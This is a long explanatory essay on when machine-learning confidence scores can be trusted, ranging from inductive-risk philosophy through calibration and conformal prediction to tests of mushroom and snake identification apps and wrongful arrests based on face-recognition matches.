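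Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That might be enough to justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everybody will therefore apply the wrong standard to one of these uses. Choosing the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to whoever knows how bad each error would be, though that person still faces an all-or-nothing choice.

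Rudner had anticipated this answer. He wrote that to report a probability of 99% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 99%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. The objection matters in practice at high thresholds. An app that reports 99% when 98% would be accurate halves the apparent chance of error, and its designer has to decide how much checking is enough to rule that out.

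Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found value judgements even earlier, in how scientists classify their data. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and the liver slides from the female rats became central to regulating it. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless would make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all cancerous would make it look more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve this, because higher doses visibly damaged the liver.

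Engineers train recognition systems on labelled images, so a bias in the labels can end up in the probabilities those systems report. Picek and colleagues, for example, labelled all non-edible species in the FungiTastic images as poisonous, reasoning that they too can cause serious health problems. That seems a sensible precaution, but it means that a "poisonous" score from a system trained on those labels is not what a toxicologist would mean by the probability of poisoning.

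### Jeffrey's reply on a phone screen

Suppose an app shows a single name once its score passes 0.75. If a user eats a mushroom because of that name, the threshold works as though poisoning were only three times as bad as wasting a mushroom (0.75 divided by 0.25). The designer may have been thinking of hobbyists who label photographs, for whom 0.75 is reasonable. A cook sees the same name and nothing about the runner-up, so can't apply a stricter standard. The vaccine example has the same problem, with monkeys as the lower-stakes use instead of hobbyists' photographs.

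So Jeffrey is right that a fixed verdict serves some users badly, but his remedy is harder to carry out. The Atlas of Danish Fungi, a public database with its own app, partly follows it by listing likely species, with photographs and descriptions for the user to compare. A list that leaves out species scoring below 1% can hide a danger almost ten thousand times larger than a forager with a million-to-one ratio should accept. Listing everything would make the dangerous species hard to spot among hundreds of harmless ones. The designer therefore has to choose which errors matter. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion with a similar argument, which starts from the form in which scientists must communicate their results. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) likewise argues that no formal method can resolve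 all the trade-offs.

Jeffrey also mentioned a second remedy, better suited to an app, in which the expert makes a separate decision for each use. An app could ask whether the user intends to eat the mushroom and, if so, apply a much higher threshold or give no verdict at all. FungiCLEF already scores systems with different penalties for different uses. Besides the hundred-to-one penalties for foragers, the 2023 contest had a set for biologists looking for new species, in which overlooking a species absent from the training data carried a penalty of 10 and wrongly flagging one that was present carried a penalty of 0.1.

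An app that asks about the intended use still needs someone to set C for the cooks. The designer would do better to publish that figure than to leave it implicit in a threshold. Users who think a poisoning is worse than 100 wasted mushrooms could then see that an app that sets C at 100 is too lax for them.

### Do very large costs forbid everything?

If C is infinite, the threshold is 100%, and no evidence is ever good enough. Nobody could eat any mushroom, even one from a supermarket. The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, leads to a similar problem if it ignores how unlikely that result is. Jeffrey called the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism because it treats nature as an opponent that knows what each person fears most. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said there was no account of when.

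One reply is that errors in the other direction also do harm. Douglas considers it implausible to care about only one kind of error. After a snakebite, someone could treat both a fatal reaction to antivenom and death from venom as infinitely bad, but then they could not use the formula to decide whether to give the antivenom.

The other reply is that people reasonably accept very small risks of terrible outcomes. Douglas gives the example of a meteorite strike, which is too unlikely to be worth planning for, and notes that US regulators set the acceptable lifetime cancer risk from some chemicals at one in a million. But this reply works only if there is good reason to believe the risk is that small. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one "edible" verdict in a million is wrong, a tester would need about three million such verdicts without an error. FungiTastic, which took twenty years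 to collect, contains only roughly 350,000 observations.

A million-to-one ratio therefore does rule out eating a wild mushroom identified only from a photograph, at least for now. This ban is much narrower than the objection implies, and the forager loses very little by obeying it, since they can still have an expert examine the whole specimen or buy cultivated mushrooms.

The threshold is harder to set for weapons, because both errors can kill. If an operator counts only deaths, and expects one from firing at a bystander and one from sparing an attacker, then the harm of wrongly firing (C) equals the harm of wrongly holding fire (c), and the threshold is 50%. Few people would accept a weapon that fires whenever its target is slightly more likely than not to be an attacker. They evidently think that killing a bystander is worse than failing to stop a killing. A larger C can reflect this,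 but people would still have to agree on how much larger it should be.

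## When a system's confidence can be believed

A threshold of 99% protects a forager only if the system has good score calibration, so that a score of 0.99 means it is right 99 times in 100. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(label is right, given a score of p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

When a system's confidence scores are reliable, about 80 of every 100 labels scored 0.8 are right. No real system achieves this exactly, so engineers measure how far the scores differ from the system's actual accuracy.

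### Measuring the gap

Suppose a tester has 100 photographs that were not used to train the network, and the species in each is known. The tester groups the photographs by the score of the network's top label, then compares each group's average score with the share of its labels that were right.

| Score of the top label | Photographs | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
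| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

A reliability diagram plots the share right against the average score. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the system is overconfident. The expected calibration error sums up the diagram in one number, by averaging the gaps and weighting each by its group's share of the photographs:

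0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.10

On average, the confidence scores differ from the system's actual accuracy by ten percentage points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap (12 percentage points here).

To be useful, a confidence score needs a low calibration error and must also be lower on the cases the system gets wrong. An app that gives every name a score of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help users find the wrong 5%.

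### Overconfident networks and a simple repair

Small neural networks of the early 2000s were usually well calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of the 2010s were more accurate but overconfident. When sorting small pictures into 100 categories, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network of a much older design. This is partly because training penalises a network for giving the right category a low score. Once the network gets nearly every training picture right, raising that score still reduces the penalty, and a large network can raise it very far. Guo and colleagues observed this pattern but did not claim to have proved the cause.

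Their repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by a constant T before the softmax turns them into scores:

score of category k = e^(z_k / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all categories j)

The engineer chooses the T that gives the highest overall probability to the true categories of a separate set of labelled pictures. If T is above 1, the scores move closer together. In the earlier mushroom example, the raw numbers were 4.0 for jizong, 2.5 for a deadly amanita and 0.5 for oyster mushroom. With T = 2, the scores change from 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 to about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.11. Jizong still comes first, so the app shows the same name and its accuracy doesn't change, but the apparent chance of poison rises from 18% to 29%.

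This one constant cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and another network's from 9.2% to 1.9% on photographs of 200 bird species. A method with thousands of adjustable constants raised the 110-layer network's calibration error to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the 5,000 pictures used to tune it.

An average gap of 1.3 points is excellent for most purposes, but it is larger than the 1% risk that the hundred-to-one penalty allows. If the gap at the top of the scale were that large, a score of 0.99 could mean a 2.3% chance of error. The 1.3-point average also comes from networks that are almost ten years old, so it doesn't show how well any present-day app is calibrated.

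### Confidence stated in words

Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, can include a phrase such as "95% sure" in their answers. The model generates that phrase as text, like the rest of its answer, and the figure may not match any score inside the network, so the stated figure needs its own calibration test.

One such test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, mostly text-only, in which models state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 1 May 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro answered 44% correctly, with an error of 38%. Amazon's Nova Pro, the weakest of the eight models listed, answered 4% correctly, with an error of 80%.

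For each of the eight models, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 82 and 97. This suggests the better models stated about the same high confidence as the weak ones, and their calibration improved mostly because they were right more often. The exam probably makes models look worse than they would in everyday use, since its makers picked questions that earlier models had failed. Stronger models have also come out since May. Still, a user who asks a chatbot how sure it is should not treat the answer as a probability without seeing a test on similar questions.

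Models can also be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants, each based on a question that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

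Much of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only 89% of the time (0.97^4). The errors must be fairly scattered, because repetition would make no difference if a model always failed the same few questions and passed the rest. The same five models also solved every family at least once in four tries, so they could do the tasks, but not every time. One correct answer about a death cap is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will be right about the next photograph of one.

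Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles, found a similar pattern, with perception causing 53% of the failures and faulty logic only 5%. The two most common single causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. None of these tests is about mushrooms, but a system that overlooks the cup at the foot of an amanita also misses a decisive cue, and it will then name the wrong species even if its reasoning is sound.

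### Similarity, new conditions and unknown species

Some of the numbers that apps display are not probabilities. The specialists told 张 and 胡 that photo tools judge how much a mushroom resembles labelled pictures. A mushroom can have a similarity of 0.95 to jizong and 0.93 to a deadly amanita, but these can't be the probabilities of each species because they add up to more than 1. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management* (Hosemann, Gries and colleagues, 2026), a review of snakebite apps, describes a snake identifier that claimed an accuracy of more than 100% for each result. To turn a similarity into a probability, an engineer has to check how often labelled cases with that similarity were the right species.

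That conversion is reliable only under the conditions in which the engineer did it. Guo and colleagues assume that the pictures used for training, tuning and testing all come from the same source, but a forager's photographs rarely come from that source. Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* says that accuracy falls sharply when undergrowth hides part of the mushroom, the light is poor, someone has cleaned the mushroom for cooking, or it is still a young button.

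The accuracy of plant identification apps depends on what the photograph shows. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* tested two apps on 5,291 photographs from field plots in Alberta, where many plants lacked the features that make identification easy. Flora Incognita identified 79.2% correctly and iNaturalist 66.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for expert surveys. For grasslike plants, including flowers or other reproductive parts in the photograph raised accuracy by 8.9% in Flora Incognita and 17.1% in iNaturalist. Confidence scores can stay calibrated if they fall with accuracy, but an engineer who tuned them on flowering plants would have no reason to expect this for plants without flowers.

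Calibration can also fail when the photographs look the same as before and only the base rate has changed. Suppose an engineer calibrates an app on a collection in which one mushroom in 40 is poisonous, and a forager uses it in a wood where one in three is. The odds of poison before anyone looks at the picture have risen from 1:39 to 1:2, a factor of 19.5. In the collection, a score of 0.99 for "edible" meant odds of poison of 1:99. In the wood, the same score means odds of 19.5:99, or a 16% chance of poison, so the app's confidence should be 84%.

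An unknown class is any input that belongs to none of the categories in the training data, such as a species the network has never learned. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* lists popular apps that recognised 210, 530 and 900 species of fungi in October 2021. Claypool, in *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation*, cites a US government figure of more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushrooms in North America. Even if all 900 species grew there, the largest of those apps would recognise fewer than one in five of the continent's fleshy mushrooms.

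The softmax makes this worse because its scores always add up to 1. A species outside the list has no score, so the known species share the whole total, and one of them may get most of it. Temperature scaling can spread the total more evenly but can't add a score for the missing species. An engineer can instead look for signs of an unknown species, such as a low top score or a picture whose internal features are far from those of every known species.

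*Open-set Classification* tests how well a fungus recognition system can tell when a specimen belongs to a species missing from its training data. The system trains on species recorded up to the end of 2021, and the test includes species first observed in 2023. The main measure is the chance that the system rates a random unknown specimen as less familiar than a random known one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. This is a fairer test than using pictures of unrelated objects, because a new species often looks very similar to a known one. The result still doesn't show how an app will perform on a particular deadly species missing from its training data, since that depends on what the species resembles.

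### A calibrated average and a rare killer

A score that is perfectly calibrated under the right conditions can still fail on the class that matters most. Suppose an app gives 10,000 mushroom photographs a score of 0.99 for "edible", and exactly 100 of the mushrooms are poisonous. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 99% of the mushrooms are edible. But the 100 may include every death cap that anyone photographed, and the app would then have called all of them edible with 99% confidence.

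The score is accurate for someone who knows nothing else about the mushroom, but it is weak evidence of how the app behaves when the mushroom is a death cap. The expected calibration error has the same limitation, because it weights groups by size and a rare species hardly affects it.

One remedy is to calibrate each species separately. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a version of temperature scaling with one temperature per class. This needs enough labelled photographs of each species, which are hardest to get for the rare ones. It also can't sort new photographs by their true species, because that isn't known yet. If the network labels a death cap "jizong", any correction based on the label will treat it as a jizong.

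### Answer sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, takes a different approach. The system gives a set of possible species, and the method guarantees how often the true one will be in it. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores. To get a 95% hit rate, an engineer can proceed like this:

1. Set aside 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
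2. For each one, calculate its strangeness, which is 1 minus the score the network gave to the true species.
3. Sort the 99 values from smallest to largest and take the 95th. Call it q.
4. For a new photograph, put every species with a score of at least 1 − q into the answer set.

If q is 0.85, for example, the set includes every species that scores at least 0.15. With the original scores of 0.80 for jizong, 0.18 for deadly amanita and 0.02 for oyster mushroom, the set is "jizong or deadly amanita". This gives a forager a much better warning than "jizong" alone, though people do not always use such sets well.

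The guarantee holds because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99, its strangeness is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling in the first 95 places, and whenever it does, the true species is in the set. A poor network has the same guarantee, but its sets contain many species. For another hit rate or number of photographs n, the engineer multiplies n + 1 by the hit rate, rounds up, and takes the strangeness at that place in the ranking of the n photographs.

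The 95% is an average over possible batches of 99 photographs as well as over new cases. With a batch this small, the long-run hit rate could easily be 92% or 97%. A larger batch narrows that range. The guarantee fails when conditions change, and no set can include a species the network never learned.

The hit rate (statisticians call it coverage) is also an average over species. Suppose a deadly species makes up 2% of 10,000 photographs.

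| | Photographs | True species in the set | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly species | 200 | 92 | 46% |
| All other species | 9,800 | 9,408 | 96% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The system's sets include the correct species 95% of the time overall, but they omit the deadly species in more than half of the pictures that show it. The rate for that species could even be zero, as long as the rate for the rest reached 97%. This is plausible because a network trained on few examples of a species will often give it a low score.

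A class-conditional version fixes this. The engineer carries out steps 1 to 3 separately for each species, so each gets its own q, and a species enters the set when its score passes its own threshold. Every species, including the rare ones, then has a hit rate of at least 95%. The engineer can also set different targets, perhaps 99.9% for deadly species and 80% for harmless ones, to account for some errors being worse than others.

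A 95% guarantee for a species needs at least 19 labelled photographs of it, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including the species in every set. Pooling all the deadly species into one group reduces the number of photographs needed, but the guarantee then covers only the group's average, so the method may still leave out one of the species too often.

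The other drawback is longer answer sets. If the network tends to give the deadly species low scores, the threshold for including it must also be low, and many harmless mushrooms will pass it. Suppose that a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the deadly mushrooms also puts the deadly species in 30% of the sets for harmless ones. Across the 10,000 photographs, 190 sets would then name the deadly species correctly and 2,940 would name it needlessly. Foragers may find the needless warnings tiresome, but they would lose only harmless mushrooms by heeding them.

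The 6,870 sets that would leave out the deadly species are more worrying, because ten of them would be for mushrooms of that species, or about one in 690. That is close to the error rate of the FungiCLEF winner's "edible" verdicts, which was acceptable at a hundred to one but not at a million to one. A guaranteed hit rate is the chance that the set includes the deadly species when the mushroom belongs to it, but a cook needs to know how likely the mushroom is to be deadly when the set leaves that species out.

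### What apps get wrong on dangerous species

Published tests of real apps are less refined. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, Hodgson and colleagues (2023) tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens that people had sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers ran each app independently, and a mycologist confirmed the species.

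| Correctly identified | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The app that did worst on poisonous mushrooms as a whole did best on death caps, so a forager could not have relied on an overall ranking to choose the best app for the deadliest species. The sample was small, though, and the confidence interval for the top app's 49% ran from 0 to 100%. User ratings were no guide either. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* reports that Mushroom Identificator had more than a million downloads and 4.3 stars out of 5 in 2021.

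Those results are dated, since the apps have had five years to improve. A newer study in *npj Science of Food*, reported by Sentinel-Times in 2026, tested 12 tools on over 100 pictures of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. The errors included a mushroom identified as an apple.

The best of the 12 did far better than the 49% that Hodgson and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different photographs, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Neither error rate gives the chance of being poisoned, which depends on how often an app gives a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible one. Mistaking a death cap for another deadly amanita would still save the forager's life, and confusing two edible species does no harm.

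Hosemann and colleagues separated these errors in snake identification. They tested three apps on 24 photographs, two for each of 12 venomous species of major medical importance.

| | Correct species | Another venomous species | Non-venomous species | No snake found | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake ID | 2 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Frog Identifier Reptile ID | 13 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI.Nature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

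Snake ID labelled ten of the 24 snakes non-venomous, and someone who believed it might not go to hospital after a bite. Frog Identifier named the right species only 13 times, but it correctly labelled 22 of the 24 as venomous. It mistook nine snakes for other venomous species, which is still dangerous if a doctor relies on the identification to choose an antivenom. AI.Nature gave no answer for any photograph, which is useless but less harmful than wrongly labelling a snake non-venomous.

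None of the AI identification apps in the review disclosed how its developers had trained or tested it, and most relied on their own internal confidence scores without outside validation. Users of those apps could not know whether a displayed confidence of 95% was reliable. These were among the more credible apps, because the researchers had excluded those with unrealistic claims or consistently poor ratings. The researchers did their work in late 2024 and the review came out in June 2026, so the apps may have changed.

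The test included no harmless snakes, so an app that called every snake venomous would never have made the dangerous error of calling a venomous snake harmless. The test was also very small, and one "non-venomous" verdict in 24 is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 21%. To show with 95% confidence that an app makes this error on fewer than 1% of venomous snakes, a tester would need about 300 photographs of venomous snakes without a single such error.

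## Why a strong face match is weak evidence on its own

The best face recognition algorithms make far fewer mistakes than any of the mushroom or snake apps. Police searches can still produce many false matches, because each search compares one face with millions of others and every comparison is another chance of error.

### One comparison or nineteen million

In one-to-one verification, a system checks whether two pictures show the same person. A passport gate, for example, compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. In a one-to-many search, the system compares one picture, called the probe, with every picture in a database and returns the closest faces.

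Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. At a passport gate where one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, only about one accepted traveller in a billion would be an impostor. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that UK police use the same kind of comparison to search around 19 million mugshots. Suppose the culprit has a 50% chance of being in that database, and the system has a 95% chance of finding a culprit who is in it.

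- Expected false matches: 19,000,000 × 0.000001 = 19
- Expected true matches: 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475
- Share of matches that are right: 0.475 / (19 + 0.475) ≈ 2.4%

Each of these matches is very strong evidence in the sense that it multiplies the odds that the person is the culprit by 950,000 (0.95 divided by 0.000001). But before the search, the chance that a given person in the database was the culprit was only one in 38 million, so the odds after a match are still only about 1 to 40.

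The match with the highest score has a better than 2.4% chance of being right, since the true culprit usually scores higher than a lookalike. But if the culprit is missing from the database, the top name is always wrong, so under these assumptions it can be right in at most 47.5% of searches. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents several wrongly arrested people, quotes the former Detroit police chief James Craig in a lawsuit filing, *First Amended Complaint* (2023), as saying that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if used by itself. His figure was a guess, but it isn't absurd given this arithmetic.

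### Measured error rates and bad photographs

The rate of one false match in a million comparisons is an assumption, and good systems can do much better. NIST, the US standards institute, tests algorithms from companies around the world. Its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported searches of galleries of up to 12 million people. With good portrait photographs, the most accurate algorithms missed fewer than 0.2% of the people who were in the gallery, and newer algorithms have improved on that.

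NIST also measures how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match. For its rankings, NIST commonly sets the threshold so that this happens in 0.3% of such searches. For a database of 19 million, that means about one false match in six billion comparisons. If the culprit is in the database half the time and the system finds 95% of those who are, 99.7% of matches at that threshold would be right.

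A face match can be excellent evidence when the photograph is good and the threshold is strict. But police often have a frame from a security camera, with the face turned away or in shadow. Grother and colleagues found that for at least 10% of images, those of poor quality or showing people who had aged a lot, the search often returned the right person but with a score no higher than a false match would get. A strict threshold would discard those matches, so investigators often search without a threshold and receive a fixed number of the closest faces. Every search then produces names, even if the culprit isn't in the database.

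Error rates also differ between groups of people. Wilding and Booth report that, in research for the UK Home Office, the algorithm that British police use gave false positives at certain settings for 0.04% of white faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 5.5% of black faces. The table shows what these rates could mean for a match, assuming that they are shares of searches and that the system finds 95% of culprits who are in the database.

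| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Matches that are right, if half of culprits are in the database | Over 99.9% | 96% | 95% |
| Matches that are right, if 5% of culprits are in the database | 99% | 56% | 48% |

An officer who has learned from experience with white suspects that matches are nearly always right could be badly wrong about the next black suspect, even if both matches have the same score.

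### Four arrests

Much of what we know about wrongful arrests comes from the people suing over them, and the police dispute some of it. But the basic facts of four cases are clear enough to show what went wrong after the search.

In 2025 a woman used a fake ID at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the ID through face recognition, which returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. The search used the picture on the card, so even a perfect match would not have shown who was holding it. Lipps alleges that the woman in the security footage had a different build, facial features and tattoos, and that the Fargo detective didn't investigate properly before he requested a warrant. Her bank records showed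 that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that they included a cigarette purchase.

Reports of how long she was detained range from four to six months. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) includes a police timeline that runs 162 days, from her arrest on 14 July to her release on 23 December. She spent the first 108 days in Tennessee, partly because of alleged probation violations unrelated to Fargo, so the match doesn't account for all of that time. Her lawyer told prosecutors about the new evidence on 12 December. By the time they released her 11 days later, she had lost her home and car.

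Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, pointed out that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that he also admitted "investigative errors" and said the tool should not have been used. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the case.

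Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face recognition search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. One anonymous search therefore led police in three counties to suspect her, and police in two of those counties had no way to know that their suspicion came from the same search.

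Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check where Williams had been, though her family's social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and they did not follow up the name on a fraudulent cheque. The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026) reports that she had previous convictions for bad cheques, which must have made the match more convincing. But many people in a mugshot database have a record, so having one does little to distinguish a true match from a false one. NDTV reports that she offered to take a polygraph and said her family could confirm where she had been. An officer told her it was "very obvious" that she was the woman in the picture. She lost her job, and five years later she still worries that it will happen again.

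The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives Robert Dillon's account of how he, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, Florida, became a suspect after a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's more than 300 miles away in Jacksonville Beach. An officer had photographed a computer screen showing the security footage, and the sheriff's office apparently used those photographs for the search. A sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage. The state's database held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so at a rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search would return about 38 false matches.

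The detective had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had told him that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon had told him by phone that he lived in Fort Myers, had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the crime. The plate result is weak evidence, since cameras miss cars and a man can travel in someone else's. But the detective had requested that search himself, and according to Dillon he left both its result and the other reasons for doubt out of the warrant application.

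Police arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. A court eventually expunged his arrest record, but people in his town still ask him about the case. He now avoids talking to children in public because he fears another accusation.

Alvi Choudhury, a British software engineer, was held for nearly ten hours after a face search matched him to a suspect in a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles from his home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth report that the suspect in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody anyway. Thames Valley Police apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers had compared the pictures themselves after the search. His picture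 was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. They have now taken a second mugshot, which future searches could also match.

The ACLU counted 15 known cases in the United States by July 2026. Its list of names doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in Kentucky and whose suit reached the news in November, so there are probably at least 16. The real number could be much higher, because police don't always tell suspects about a search, and people can't complain about a search they never learn of. As with the French mushroom records, nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many matches led to correct arrests.

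### Would a high enough probability justify an arrest?

These arrests followed poor searches or poor checks. It is harder to say what police should do with a match from a clear picture and a strict threshold, which might be 99.7% likely to be right. The argument for acting on it has three premises:

1. Police may arrest a person if it is sufficiently probable that the person committed the crime.
2. A face match can make this sufficiently probable.
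3. Only the probability matters, whatever kind of evidence it comes from.

If all three premises are true, a good enough match justifies an arrest without any other evidence. The second can be true if a clear recording shows the crime itself, but the person in a picture isn't always the one who committed the crime. Philosophers have mostly disputed the third.

L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. The chance that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court only requires a claim to be more likely true than false. By that standard the organisers should win, and they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Cohen concluded that legal proof can't be a matter of ordinary probability.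 Even if 999 of the spectators were gatecrashers, many people would still object to penalising someone merely for sitting in the stands.

A face match seems like better evidence than a headcount, since it concerns one person's face. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence needs a suitable causal connection to what the person did. When a witness reports seeing a man climb the fence, his climbing caused the report, whereas the headcount would be the same whoever had climbed. A true face match has the right connection, because the culprit's face produced the picture and the picture produced the match. In a false match, the picture shows someone other than the person identified. Thomson's test therefore explains why a true match is more than a statistic, but a detective can't apply it without first knowing whether the match is true.

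*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) calls evidence "sensitive" if it would have been different had the person been innocent. The rodeo headcount fails this test, while a reliable witness passes it. A true face match also seems to pass, because if someone else had robbed the bank, the camera would have recorded someone else's face. But even when the evidence against one person is sensitive, a search that always returns a list would have produced a suspect whoever the robber was.

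Enoch and colleagues think courts should care about sensitivity because of its connection to incentives, not for its own sake. If a court will penalise spectators because of a headcount, buying a ticket barely protects any one of them, so they have less reason to buy it. Face searches raise the same problem. Choudhury was already obeying the law, but this could not protect him because an earlier police mistake had put his face in the database.

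There is also a good case for relying on a strong face match. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see things in good light are usually right about them, which is also a generalisation. If a face match is right more often than an eyewitness, refusing to use it leads to more mistakes, some of which also harm innocent people. Courts already accept DNA matches, whose strength as evidence depends on how rare the profile is.

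Schauer seems right that a match should count as evidence, but it doesn't follow that police should stop there. The 99.7% probability assumed a 50% chance that the culprit was in the database. It falls to about 94% if that chance is 5%, and a detective rarely knows which figure is closer. More evidence is also usually easy to get. Police arrested Dillon more than eight months after the match, so taking a few days to check his whereabouts would not have harmed the investigation. Waiting is valuable here because police can still arrest a suspect after checking bank records, but they can't give back months spent in jail. The case for waiting is weaker if the suspect is about to flee or hurt someone.

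### A lead that nobody has to follow up

Most police forces already accept that a match isn't enough. The Jacksonville Beach policy called results "strictly investigative leads", and Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, requires agencies to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive". Under a police policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio's suit against a detective to proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Osorio says the detective's department also had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

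Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a November report in which the UK police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that facial recognition results were intelligence rather than evidence. The inspectorate also found that others did too little further checking and that, in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results.

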